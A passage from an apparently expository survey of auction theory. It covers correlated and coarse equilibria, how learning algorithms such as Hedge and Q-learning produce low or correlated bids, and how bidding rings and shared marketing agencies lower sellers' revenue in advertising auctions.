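The item always goes to a bidder with the highest value, so the bidders gain whatever the seller loses. A second-price auction would still earn 0.563 regardless of the signals, if bidders bid their values.

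In the last row's scheme, if only one bidder has value 1, that bidder hears "weak". If both do, the centre tosses a coin to decide which hears "weak" and which hears "strong". A bidder who hears "strong" therefore knows that its rival has value 1 and has heard "weak". A bidder who hears "weak" thinks its rival has value 0 with probability 0.4, so it bids zero 40% of the time and otherwise randomises over bids up to 0.6. The bidder who hears "strong" knows that its rival won't bid above 0.6, so it has no need to either. A bidder earns 0.4 on average after either signal, compared with 0.25 for a bidder with value 1 who hears no signal.

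This assumes that the centre already knows the values. If it had to ask the bidders, one with value 1 would do better to report 0. The centre would then always tell a rival with value 1 "weak", and that rival would bid zero 40% of the time. By bidding slightly more than zero, the misreporting bidder would win against every rival with value 0 and 40% of those with value 1, and would earn 0.55 instead of 0.4.

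Azacis and Vida proved that every scheme in which each signal depends only on the rival's reported value fails, because bidders gain by lying about their own values. For the same reason, bidders can't gain by simply talking to each other before the auction. Azacis and Vida conjecture that schemes with correlated signals also fail, and consider Lopomo, Marx and Sun's result on a grid of bids the closest to a proof. A centre that could stop bidders from bidding more than their reported values would solve the problem of lying, because a bidder who had reported a value of 0 could not outbid anybody.

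Azacis and Vida compare their centre to a trade association such as the Sugar Institute, which collected data from American sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936 and gave them less information than it had. This fits the finding that vague information serves bidders best. The refiners also reported honestly, which the model can't explain. Azacis and Vida suggest they did so partly because their accounts were audited.

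### When coarse equilibria allow low prices

A coarse equilibrium with private values needs a rule about when a bidder must commit. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, assume that a bidder first learns its own value and may then commit to a fixed bid. The mediator draws a whole bidding rule for each bidder before anyone's value is known, so the recommendations can't reveal anything about a rival's value. If s₁ and s₂ are the rules drawn for the two bidders, and v₂ is the rival's value, the condition for every value v and every fixed bid y is

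E[(v − s₁(v)) × win(s₁(v))] ≥ E[(v − y) × win(y)],

where each average is over the draw of the rules and over v₂, and win now compares a bid with s₂(v₂).

Ahunbay and Bichler study symmetric bidders with independent values and ask when the usual equilibrium is the only one that meets this condition. They consider only cases where both bidders always receive the same smooth rule. If bids always rise with values, the usual equilibrium is the only one, whatever the distribution of values. If the rules may also have flat stretches, where bidders with different values submit the same bid, it is still the only one when the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, meaning that higher values are less common than lower ones.

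The shape of the distribution matters because it determines how much bidders could gain by pooling, or submitting the same low bid whatever their values. Suppose two bidders both bid zero. Each wins half the time and a bidder with value v earns v/2. Compare this with winning for certain at the usual equilibrium bid:

- If the chance of a value below v is √v, low values are common, the usual bid is v/3 and a certain win would leave 2v/3, which is more than v/2.
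- If the chance is v, all values are equally likely, the usual bid is v/2 and a certain win would leave v/2.
- If the chance is v², high values are common, the usual bid is 2v/3 and a certain win would leave only v/3.

In the last case, every bidder would rather share the item at a price of zero than win it for certain at the usual price. Bidders can't pool at zero all the time, since somebody would then commit to bidding 0.01. But they can mix low and high prices, as in the example with three prices, so that no fixed bid does better than following the shared signal. Ahunbay and Bichler give examples of coarse equilibria in which bidders with high values pool in this way. An extreme case is a distribution with nearly all values close to 1. This is almost the auction in which two bidders each value the item at 1, where the seller can earn as little as 0.264.

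They also tested this numerically for two bidders with up to 21 possible values and bids. When the distribution was concave, the largest possible distance between bids in a coarse equilibrium and the usual bids shrank as they refined the grid. It also seemed to shrink for uniform values, the borderline case. But many realistic distributions aren't concave, including the normal distribution, whose density rises up to the mean. In all-pay auctions the distance shrank regardless of the distribution.

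If we know only that no bidder would have done better by making the same bid every time, we can't conclude that the bids are independent or competitive, even when the bidders' values are independent.

### Revenue when the seller doesn't know what bidders know

A seller may know how bidders' values are distributed but nothing about the signals they receive. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, find the lowest distribution of winning bids that can arise under any signals and any equilibrium, for any symmetric distribution of values, including correlated ones. They can search over joint distributions of values and bids without listing the signals that might produce them, because the possible outcomes are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria.

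Their main example has two bidders and a pure common value, uniform between 0 and 1. The item is worth 1/2 on average whoever wins, so signals affect only how the seller and bidders divide this amount. If both bidders know the value, or neither does, each bids the item's expected value given what they know, and average revenue is 1/2. If one knows the value and the other knows nothing about it, the informed bidder bids half the value and average revenue is 1/3.

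Revenue can fall further if the bidders receive independent signals s₁ and s₂ and the value equals the higher of the two. Each signal is below s with probability √s, so the higher signal is uniform, as the value has to be. In equilibrium each bidder bids a third of its signal, so the price is a third of the value and expected revenue is 1/6.

A bidder who raises its bid also wins some items for which its rival had the higher signal. The profit on these extra items exactly offsets the higher price the bidder pays for the items it would have won anyway, so each bidder is indifferent between its own bid and any higher bid its rival might make.

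No other signals lead to lower revenue. Suppose the price β(v) rises with the value v, and each bidder wins half the time at every price. A bidder could replace all its bids below β(w) with β(w) and win every item worth less than w. This must not earn more than the half of those items that it already wins:

w²/2 − w × β(w) ≤ (1/2) × (w²/2 − ∫₀ʷ β(v) dv).

The lowest price schedule that satisfies this for every w is β(v) = v/3, which averages 1/6. Bergemann and colleagues show that schedules that don't rise with the value can't give the seller a lower average price. With n bidders, the schedule is v(n − 1)/(2n − 1), and the guarantee is (n − 1)/(4n − 2).

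These bidders see their signals before they bid. If they can only commit to a fixed bid in advance, as in a coarse equilibrium, revenue can be lower still. In the worst case all bidders submit the same bid, because a losing bid below the price would let a fixed bid win more often. If each bidder earns u in total, a fixed bid of β(w) wins all items worth less than w, so the condition becomes

w²/2 − w × β(w) ≤ u.

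The lowest price is then w/2 − u/w, or zero where this is negative. With two bidders, u must equal half of the expected value left after paying the seller, which gives u = 0.226 and revenue of 0.047. Both bidders bid zero for every item worth less than 0.673, and an item worth 1 sells for only 0.27.

| Bidders | Lowest revenue if bidders can react to their signals | Lowest revenue if they can only commit to a fixed bid |
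|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both columns approach 1/4 because each bidder's share of the profit becomes negligible when there are many bidders. A bid of β(w) wins items worth w/2 on average, so β(w) must be at least w/2 to deter it. Prices equal to half the value average 1/4. Even unlimited competition therefore doesn't guarantee the seller the full average value of 1/2.

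The gap between these guarantees and the baseline revenue of 1/3 doesn't measure the revenue lost to correlated bids. The baseline example has more value to divide, because its two bidders have separate private values and the higher one averages 2/3, while the item in the common-value example is worth 1/2 on average. The baseline bidders also know their own values exactly, while the common-value bidders may have only a vague signal. Finally, 1/3 is the revenue from one particular equilibrium, while 1/6 and 0.047 are minimums over many.

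A fairer comparison keeps the two independent uniform values and changes only what the bidders know. Bergemann and colleagues' formula then gives minimum revenue of 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096. The signals that produce this minimum leave bidders unsure of their own values and reveal only the lower value to the bidder with the higher one. If bidders know their own values, the minimum is between 0.096 and 1/3, but Bergemann and colleagues give an exact formula only for values with two possible levels. Revenue can reach the full 2/3 if bidders know roughly what the highest value is but not who has it.

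They also describe a case where each bidder sees its rival's value but not its own. If each bids half of what it sees, neither can gain by bidding differently, because the items a bidder wins with any bid are worth, on average, exactly what it pays. The bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2 and revenue is 1/3, as in the baseline, but the item always goes to the bidder who values it less.

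## Bidding algorithms that learn from common feedback

A correlated equilibrium needs a signal that reaches several bidders. When programs bid against each other thousands of times a day, the record of past auctions can serve as that signal, even if no program knows that the others are learning. Many advertisers leave their bidding to such programs. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, cite data from large ad auctions in which bids are largely consistent with no-regret learning.

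### How Hedge makes bids move together

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is a standard no-regret algorithm. After each round it works out what every available bid would have earned in that round and adds the result to that bid's running total. In the next round it chooses bid b with probability proportional to

exp(η × total past payoff of b),

where η is the learning rate. A higher rate makes the algorithm favour past winners more strongly. Each program makes its own random draw, so the bids in any one round are independent given the history. But the weights behind those draws all come from the same past auctions.

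Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 and may bid 0.2 or 0.6. The seller offers two identical items in every round, one for each bidder, so the bidders don't affect each other directly. A bidder gets its item and pays its own bid if the bid meets the reserve price, which the bidders learn only afterwards. The reserve is zero in rounds 1 to 5, 0.5 in rounds 6 to 15, and zero again in rounds 16 to 25. A bid of 0.6 therefore earns 0.4 in every round, while a bid of 0.2 earns 0.8 when the reserve is zero and nothing when it is 0.5. The learning rate is 1.

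| Start of round | Past payoff of 0.2 | Past payoff of 0.6 | Chance that a given bidder bids 0.2 | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In each row, the last column is the square of the one before it, as independence requires. Over rounds 6 to 25 as a whole, each bidder bids 0.2 half the time, but both do so 31% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence. The correlation between the pooled bids is 0.24, and it rises to 0.67 if the learning rate is tripled. The history plays the same role as the date did for the florists, except that nobody announces it and an outsider would have to reconstruct it from past auctions.

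The reserve price drove the phases in this example, but learners can also produce phases without a reserve price. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, in which the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one and each bidder pays its own bid per click. With two bidders who value a click at 1, slightly outbidding the rival is profitable until the price reaches about 0.5. At that point a bidder does just as well by bidding zero and taking the lower slot, and the climb can begin again. In the Nash equilibrium, the bidders randomise independently between 0 and 0.5. The two Hedge programs' bids instead rose and fell together, so closely that their plotted lines coincided. The seller received 31% of the total value, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

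### What the no-regret guarantee allows

An algorithm's regret is the payoff of the best fixed bid in hindsight minus the payoff it received. In rounds 6 to 25 of the example, either fixed bid would have earned 8.0. A Hedge bidder earns 7.7 on average because its bids lag behind the reserve, so its regret is 0.3. To have no regret in the long run, Hedge has to lower its learning rate over time, roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. The phases would then have to get longer for the correlation to last.

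To see why no-regret play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and tells each of the two bidders to repeat its bid from that round. A bidder who follows the mediator has an expected payoff equal to the average payoff its algorithm earned. A bidder who instead commits to a fixed bid can expect that bid's average payoff against the other bidder's past bids. Committing can raise the expected payoff by at most the algorithm's average regret per round, which shrinks to zero.

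Revenue can therefore be as low as 26% of the second-highest value. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, as in the earlier one with three prices, two bidders with value 1 always bid the same amount. They spend a quarter of the rounds at each of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Revenue averages 0.4575 and each bidder earns 0.271. If bids must be whole cents, a bidder's best fixed bid against these bids is 0.47, which would earn less, 0.265. Some no-regret algorithms settle into this pattern. Each can follow a fixed schedule of bids as long as the other does, and switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other departs from the schedule.

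A stronger notion of regret rules out such patterns. Swap regret is how much more an algorithm could have earned by choosing a replacement for each bid it used and making that replacement every time. In the example, a bidder could replace 0 with 0.01, 0.46 with 0.47, and so on. It would then win every round and earn 0.5325 on average, so its swap regret is 0.26 per round although its ordinary regret is zero. If every bidder's swap regret per round goes to zero, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, so with fixed values, average revenue is at least the second-highest value in the limit.

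How long that takes depends on how finely bidders can adjust their bids. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, consider bids in steps of 1/k, between 0 and 1. If no bidder can gain more than ε per round by swapping its bids, they show that revenue is at least

v₂ − 3/k − Cεk²,

where v₂ is the second-highest value and C is a constant. With the best known general algorithm, the last term falls below a chosen error, up to a constant, after about k⁵ divided by the square of that error. Earlier arguments gave a bound that grew faster than any fixed power of k. The proof treats the lowest possible revenue as a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of bids. Any valid solution of the dual program puts a floor under that minimum, so it was enough to find one good solution.

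The guaranteed convergence is still slow. With bids in steps of 0.01 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹² rounds, ignoring constants. Coarse steps are unattractive because the 3/k term would allow a loss of 0.3 with steps of 0.1. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments, revenue converged faster than the bound implies.

### Where mean-based learners settle in first-price auctions

Hedge has only the weaker guarantee, but it is also mean-based, meaning that it gives very little probability to any bid whose average past payoff is clearly below that of the best bid. This rules out the four-price pattern. Against that record, always bidding 0 would earn 0.125 and always bidding 0.47 would earn 0.265, so a mean-based learner would almost never bid 0.

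Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if two mean-based bidders in a first-price auction settle on a stable distribution of bids, the bidder with the higher value wins and the average price approaches the lower value. In their simulations, Hedge bidders settled this way, although very slowly when their values were equal.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* that whether mean-based bidders with fixed values reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how many of them share the highest value.

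| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds in equilibrium approaches 1 | Bidding rules themselves settle down |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | Not always |
| One | Not always | Not always |

Suppose the highest value is 10 and bids are whole numbers. With three bidders who have this value, bidding 1 beats bidding 0 whatever the others do, so all three learn to stop bidding 0. Once nobody bids 0, bidding 2 beats bidding 1, and the process continues until all three bid 9. With only two such bidders, the last step, from 8 to 9, brings no gain. If both bid 8, each earns 2 half the time, and a bidder who raised its bid to 9 would earn 1 every time, which is the same on average. Both 8 and 9 are therefore equilibrium prices, and the bidders can move between them indefinitely.

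When only one bidder has the highest value, its rivals lose in equilibrium. If the values are 10 and 7, the second bidder earns nothing from any losing bid, so it has no incentive to keep its bid near 7. When its bids drift down, the first bidder has reason to bid less too. Deng and colleagues proved that play can fail to converge in this case under Follow the Leader, which always chooses the bid with the best past record. In their experiments, the bidding rules produced by Hedge also failed to settle.

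### Losers who stop learning in second-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan found that Hedge bidders in second-price auctions don't necessarily learn to bid their values, even though doing so is optimal whatever the others do. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won nearly every round. From then on, every bid the other bidder could make earned zero, so its weights stopped changing while they were still spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. The average price was about 0.27, just over half the 0.5 that truthful bidding would have produced.

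The low price also gives people a reason to misreport their values to their own software. Someone with a value of 0.4 who reports it truthfully would always lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. By reporting 1 instead, that person would win every round and pay about 0.27.

The winner's learning cuts off the feedback that the runner-up needs, so the outcome depends on which of them learns faster. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that if both bidders use the Hedge algorithm and the winner's learning rate is at least as high as the runner-up's, the runner-up keeps bidding below its value on average. This holds for essentially any deterministic auction in which bidding one's value is optimal. If the runner-up learns strictly faster, it learns to bid its value in a second-price auction.

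Aggarwal and colleagues propose randomising the auction slightly, so that a losing bidder's truthful bid earns strictly more than any other. For example, the seller might run a second-price auction 99% of the time, and otherwise pick a bidder at random and offer it the item at a random price between 0 and 1. With values of 1 and 0.5, the seller would then earn 0.498 on average from truthful bidders, compared with 0.27. The seller needs the randomness mainly while the bidders are learning. With one fixed auction, the seller's total loss relative to truthful second-price bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Switching once to an ordinary second-price auction, at a time fixed in advance, reduces that to about √T.

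These results assume that each bidder's value stays the same from round to round. When values change, a bidder who usually loses sometimes has the higher value and gets feedback it would otherwise lack. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that when values are redrawn at random every round, learners come to bid truthfully in second-price auctions and reach the Bayes-Nash equilibrium in first-price auctions. According to Deng and colleagues, the first-price result covers only two symmetric bidders with uniform values. In *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) simulated symmetric bidders whose values changed every round. Some used Hedge, and others used EXP3-IX, which observes only its own payoffs. The results were close to the theoretical predictions, including revenue equivalence.

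A common history correlates bids only while the algorithms keep adjusting. Once they settle on a bidding rule, the history no longer changes how they bid, and independent values lead to independent bids again.

### Q-learning and the first-price auction

The most widely discussed low prices come from a different kind of learner. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two programs bid against each other using Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible bid. After bidding b, a program updates only that bid's score:

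new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (payoff + γ × highest score).

Here α = 0.05 is the weight on the latest result, and γ = 0.99 is the weight on future payoffs. The program normally chose the bid with the highest score, but it tried a random bid 2.5% of the time at first, and less and less often after that. Both bidders valued the item at 1, and bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

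In the second-price auction, revenue averaged 0.95, which is both the highest possible bid and the Nash equilibrium bid. In the first-price auction, it averaged 0.24. The two programs always ended up bidding the same amount, but that amount varied widely between runs, so bids pooled across runs are perfectly correlated. Most of the seller's loss comes from individual bids being far lower than in equilibrium, not from the correlation.

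Low bids last because a higher bid ends up with a lower score once both programs use it. If both bid b forever, the score of b approaches 50(1 − b), which is 35 for a bid of 0.30 and 32.5 for a bid of 0.35. Suppose both have been bidding 0.30, and one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other starts losing, tries different bids and eventually moves to 0.35 as well. Each then wins half the time again, and the score of 0.35 falls towards 32.5. The first program's score for 0.30 is still close to 35, because it hasn't used that bid since. It goes back to 0.30, and the other may follow.

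In a second-price auction, a program that outbids its rival gains nothing by lowering its bid, because it pays the rival's bid. In a first-price auction, the most profitable winning bid is one step above the rival's, which keeps the bids close together and helps the programs return to matching bids at a lower price.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. One is that a second-price auction might be easier to learn because it has a dominant strategy. They tried auctions with no dominant strategy, in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, and the programs still competed more often as the weight on the losing bid rose. Another is that random experiments rarely hit on the few bids that would be profitable in a first-price auction, but the results barely changed when the programs could try only neighbouring bids. Finally, the programs might never discover collusion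 in a second-price auction. When bids started at 0.4 in both formats, prices stayed low in the first-price auction, but the second-price auction returned to competition.

Bids don't fall to 0.05 because a bid of 0.05 almost never wins while the rival is still choosing at random. When the programs could also make negative bids, which amount to staying out, they settled on the lowest prices more often. Adding a third bidder made low prices harder to sustain at γ = 0.99, but low prices returned at γ = 0.999.

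### Telling bidders the price they needed to beat

When Google switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated a similar rule. A program given this price can calculate what every bid would have earned and update all its scores at once, as Hedge does. In the example, once both programs bid 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would earn nothing, so its score falls towards 0.99 × 32.5, or about 32.2, while the score for bidding 0.40 rises towards 32.8. The programs therefore raise their bids instead of lowering them. In the simulations, they ended up close to the competitive price, usually at 0.90.

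Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, reached different results with a broader design that varied ten features of the auction and the algorithm at once, including the format, the number of bidders, the patience γ and the way the programs update their scores. Rawat ran 1,024 simulations of 100,000 auctions each, with Q-learning bidders who all valued the item at 1. First-price auctions earned 0.819 on average and second-price auctions 0.813, a difference that chance could easily explain. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 0.17, or 21% of the average, more than any other change.

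Feedback also had a different effect in Rawat's experiment, where programs that updated every score in hindsight earned the seller less than programs that updated only the score of the bid they had made. Rawat also tested programs that remember the previous winning bid and keep a separate set of scores for each possible value of it.

| Experiment | Use of information | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
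| Banchio and Skrzypacz, first-price, fixed values | Update all scores in hindsight | From 0.24 to about 0.90 |
| Rawat, Q-learning, fixed values | Update all scores in hindsight | −0.07 |
| Rawat, Q-learning, fixed values | Remember the last winning bid | +0.04 |
| Rawat, Q-learning, values that change each round | Remember the last winning bid | −0.10 |
| Rawat, Thompson sampling, values that change each round | Remember the last winning bid | −0.04 |

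Thompson sampling chooses each bid with the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. Rawat's figures are averages over both auction formats, but the hindsight penalty is smaller in first-price auctions (about 0.035) than in second-price ones (about 0.11). One possible reason is that a bidder who can compare all bids in a second-price auction sees that every winning bid would have cost the same, and so has no reason to prefer the high ones. Rawat deliberately measures only outcomes and doesn't test such explanations.

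The two uses of information can have opposite effects on prices. Correcting the scores of old bids removes the errors that make a return to low prices attractive. A program that remembers the last winning bid can respond to what its rival did, which it must do to reward low bids and punish high ones. Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that disclosure could backfire in this way if bidders switched to programs with a memory. Rawat's results with changing values are consistent with that warning, but the result with fixed values is not.

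The studies also trained their bidders very differently. Rawat's programs began by bidding at random and reduced their experimentation gradually over the first 90% of the run, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz's rarely experimented. Half of Rawat's programs gave no weight to future payoffs (γ = 0), and the rest used γ = 0.95. Raising γ from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by 0.09, but this doesn't account for the whole difference between the studies' results. Rawat's closest case to Banchio and Skrzypacz's has two patient bidders who update one score at a time. Adding up the largest estimated effects for that case puts first-price revenue only about 0.02 below second-price revenue, compared with a gap of 0.71 in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study.

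Which auction format earns more depends on the bidding algorithm. When values changed each round, first-price auctions earned 9% to 19% less than second-price auctions in all three of Rawat's experiments with unconstrained learners. When programs spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as many advertisers' programs do, first-price auctions earned 9% more under one control rule and 29% more under another. A finding about Q-learners is therefore weak evidence for choosing the format of a real advertising auction.

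### Collusion or poor exploration?

Low prices in these simulations could mean that the programs have learned to collude, or only that they have failed to find better bids. Rawat cites a distinction by Emilio Calvano and colleagues between genuine collusion, which programs sustain by punishing a rival that competes, and spurious collusion, which results from too little exploration but can produce the same prices.

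Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs could not deliberately punish a rival, because they kept no record of past bids apart from their scores and did not treat the rival as a player. One possible explanation for the low bids is that the programs stopped experimenting too soon. To check this, Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the rate of experiments at one in a thousand for 100 million auctions. The first-price bids stayed low, but they moved among several low prices instead of settling at one.

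*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeats Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment with other settings and finds that the low prices depend on how the programs' scores are set up. Banchio and Skrzypacz started every score at 100, more than any bid could earn in the long run, to make the programs try every bid. Each bid's score then falls as the program uses it, and a program can get stuck at low bids while the scores are falling.

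Theory supports both sides to some extent. Rawat cites a proof by Connor Douglas and colleagues that bandit algorithms (which learn only from the payoffs of their own choices) always reach collusive outcomes in repeated games if they don't randomise, and that continued random exploration prevents this. Banchio and Mantegazza explain how low prices can arise without any strategy. When programs explore rarely, their errors in estimating payoffs become correlated, which synchronises their choices. The common history thus affects Q-learners and Hedge similarly, except that Q-learners share mistakes as well as information.

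Recent work suggests that better algorithms may not remove the problem. In 2025 Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Also in 2025, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices near the monopoly level can arise without threats when one firm uses a no-regret algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue. Neither result concerns auctions. In the auction simulations, poor estimates are a more likely explanation than learned punishment, since Banchio and Skrzypacz's low prices disappeared as soon as the programs could correct their old scores. The seller loses the same amount either way, but correcting estimates would not stop programs that had learned to punish.

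*Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) proposes replacing independent learning with a real mediator. A platform that already runs its customers' bidding would recommend correlated bidding rules that no customer gains by departing from, which could avoid the cycles and might raise revenue. To find such rules, the platform needs a number of samples of each bidder's values that grows only slightly faster than n/ε², where n is the number of bidders and ε is the largest gain from departing that the platform will accept. The proof requires the bidders' values to be independent.

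## Bidders who share an agency, software or a language model

Fu and Lin's mediator is only a proposal, but many advertisers already have an outsider bid for them, and rivals often choose the same one. The effect on prices depends on what the rivals share. An agent who bids for several of them knows all their values and sets all their bids. Firms that each run a copy of one program on their own data share a bidding rule but know nothing about each other. Bidders who use the same trained model to estimate an item's value share its estimates, including its errors.

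| Rivals share | Are bids correlated if values are independent? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Yes, negatively or positively | The clients, or the agent if it keeps the savings |
| A program | Not unless the copies read the same data | Nobody, unless the supplier makes every copy bid low |
| A trained model | Yes, if the copies make the same mistakes | In a second-price auction, the seller if there are two bidders, the bidders if there are many |

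### One agent for two of three bidders

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 10, 8 and 3. If they bid separately, the first wins and pays 8. If one agent represents the two strongest, it bids 10 for the stronger client and nothing for the other, so the price falls to 3. The winner's profit rises from 2 to 7 and the seller's revenue falls by 5, although the same bidder gets the item.

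The client with value 8 has no reason to object. It would have lost anyway, and it would still face a bid of 10 if it left the agent and bid alone. An agent for the bidders with values 10 and 3 could not have lowered the price, because it would not control the bidder with value 8, who sets the price.

If the three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's two clients have the two highest values a third of the time. The price then drops from the second-highest value to the third-highest, or from 1/2 to 1/4 on average. Average revenue across all auctions falls from 1/2 to 5/12. With ten bidders, the two clients have the two highest values in only one auction in 45, and average revenue falls by about 0.002 from 0.818.

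The clients' values are independent, but the bids the agent submits have a correlation of −0.8, because one of them is always zero. The correlation alone doesn't explain the lower price. The agent also changes the distribution of each client's bid, which is now zero half the time.

### Bidding rings

An agent of this kind acts as a bidding ring. In *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, Graham and Marshall (1987) found that rings of any size are viable in these two formats and that each member gains more as the ring grows.

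Collusion is harder in a first-price auction, because the ring's designated winner has to bid low and another member can then outbid it. In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2006) compare a ring that can only recommend bids with one that submits them for its members. A ring that only recommends bids can remove all competition between its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price auction, where several members must submit bids that are close together. Otherwise a member told to bid high enough to keep the others out would lower its bid. A ring that submits its members' bids can remove the competition in both formats, as an agency can. Even then, members of a first-price ring may be tempted to bid through a stand-in whom the ring doesn't control, which reduces the gains from colluding.

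The ring also has to learn its members' values. If the agent bids for whichever client reports the higher value, the client with value 8 gains by reporting 11, because it would then win at a price of 3 and earn 5. The agent can prevent this by first running its own second-price auction among its clients. The client with value 10 pays the agent 8, and the agent pays the seller 3 and has 5 left to keep or share.

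Marshall and Marx describe a way for a ring to share its gain before anyone knows who will win the main auction. The member with the highest report pays what the right to bid would be worth to the member with the second-highest report. Suppose a ring has two members, there is one outsider, and all three values are uniform between 0 and 1. The right to bid against the outsider is worth v²/2 to a member with value v. If the members' values are 0.8 and 0.6, the stronger one pays 0.6²/2 = 0.18. Each member also receives 1/24 (about 0.042), which is half the average payment. Each member does best to report honestly because the payment depends on the other member's report. A member's average profit rises from 1/12 to 1/8, and the whole gain comes from the seller.

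*Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) found that a ring whose members can't pay each other can do no better than submit identical bids, while one that can make payments and keep out new entrants in effect auctions the item again among its members. Take two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 in a first-price auction without a reserve. If both always bid zero, each earns 1/4 on average, compared with 1/6 when they compete, but half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. If they buy it for nothing and then auction it between themselves, each earns 1/3 on average.

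According to Graham and Marshall, the seller's best response to a ring is a reserve price. If the two uniform bidders form a ring, they act as one bidder whose value is the higher of the two. With a reserve of r, the seller then earns r(1 − r²) on average, which peaks at 0.385 when r = 0.577. Without a reserve, the seller would earn nothing. If the bidders compete, the best reserve is 0.5 and the seller earns 0.417, so with the best reserve in each case, the ring reduces the seller's revenue by about 8%.

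### Agencies in search advertising

Search engines sell several advertising slots on a page at once. In the generalized second-price auction, which Google has used, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next-highest gets the second slot, and so on. Each advertiser pays the bid just below its own for every click. Large advertisers usually bid through marketing agencies, many of which belong to a few international networks.

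*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) gives an example in which five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. If the advertisers compete, the search engine earns 96. An agency then takes over the bidding for the advertisers with values 5 and 3.

| Advertiser's value per click | Bid if all compete | Bid with the agency |
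|---|---|---|
| 5 (agency's client) | Above 3.15 | Above 2.90 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| 3 (agency's client) | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agency lowers its weaker client's bid from 2.30 to 1.80. This cuts the price of the second slot, so the independent advertiser in that slot saves 0.50 on each of 10 clicks, or 5 in total. Because the second slot is now cheaper, that advertiser has less reason to compete for the top one and lowers its own bid by 0.25. The agency's stronger client then saves 0.25 on each of 20 clicks, or another 5. Revenue falls to 86. Half the savings go to the independent advertiser, and the client whose bid the agency lowered gains nothing.

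The search engine would lose the same amount in a Vickrey auction for the slots, where each advertiser pays for the clicks the others lose because of it and independent advertisers bid their true values. In the comparisons by Decarolis and colleagues, the generalized second-price auction never earned more than the Vickrey auction, although economists usually regard the Vickrey auction as especially vulnerable to collusion. The generalized second-price auction earned less in some cases when the agency could choose its bids more freely, and it could also give slots to the wrong advertisers.

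In one model, the agency can't move money between clients, which limits how far it can harm one client to benefit another. Suppose three clients in a Vickrey auction for slots value a click at 40, 25 and 9. The agency could raise their combined profit from 650 to 655 by moving the middle client from the second slot to the third. That client would then earn 145, but it could earn 150 by leaving the agency and bidding alone, so the agency keeps it in the second slot. Competition between agencies doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When several agencies each bid for several clients, the auction may have no stable set of bids, and the bidding can cycle.

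Two empirical studies suggest that the losses are substantial. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017, when the four largest agency networks had about 70% of search volume. A simple comparison of keywords could mislead, because popular keywords might attract both high prices and large agencies, so they used changes in concentration caused by 21 acquisitions and two divestments of agencies. In the affected markets, concentration rose by an average of 245 points on the Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared market shares), about what a merger between networks with shares of 10% and 12% would produce. An increase of that size lowered Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3%, through lower prices per click rather than fewer keywords or searches.

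This estimate covers everything that larger agencies do, including better targeting and possibly dividing up keywords so that clients don't bid on each other's brand names. It leaves out Google's later responses, such as changing reserve prices and offering fewer slots.

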